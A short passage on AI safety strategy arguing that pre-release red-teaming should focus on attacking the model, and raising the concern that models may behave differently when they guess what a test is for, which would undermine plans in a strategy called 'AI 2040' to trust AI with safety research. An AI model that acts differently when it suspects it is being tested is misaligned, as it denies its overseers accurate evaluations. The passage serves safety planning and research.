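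A company about to release a model should spend most of its red-teaming budget on attacking the model, since it can fix the flaws it finds within weeks. The results of these attacks also matter to people who write strategies. *AI 2040* relies on AI systems doing years of safety research during a pause, after people have tested whether the systems can be trusted. If models in the mid-2030s still behave differently when they guess what a test is for, planners will have trouble knowing when to trust them. Testers can start measuring this problem on current models.
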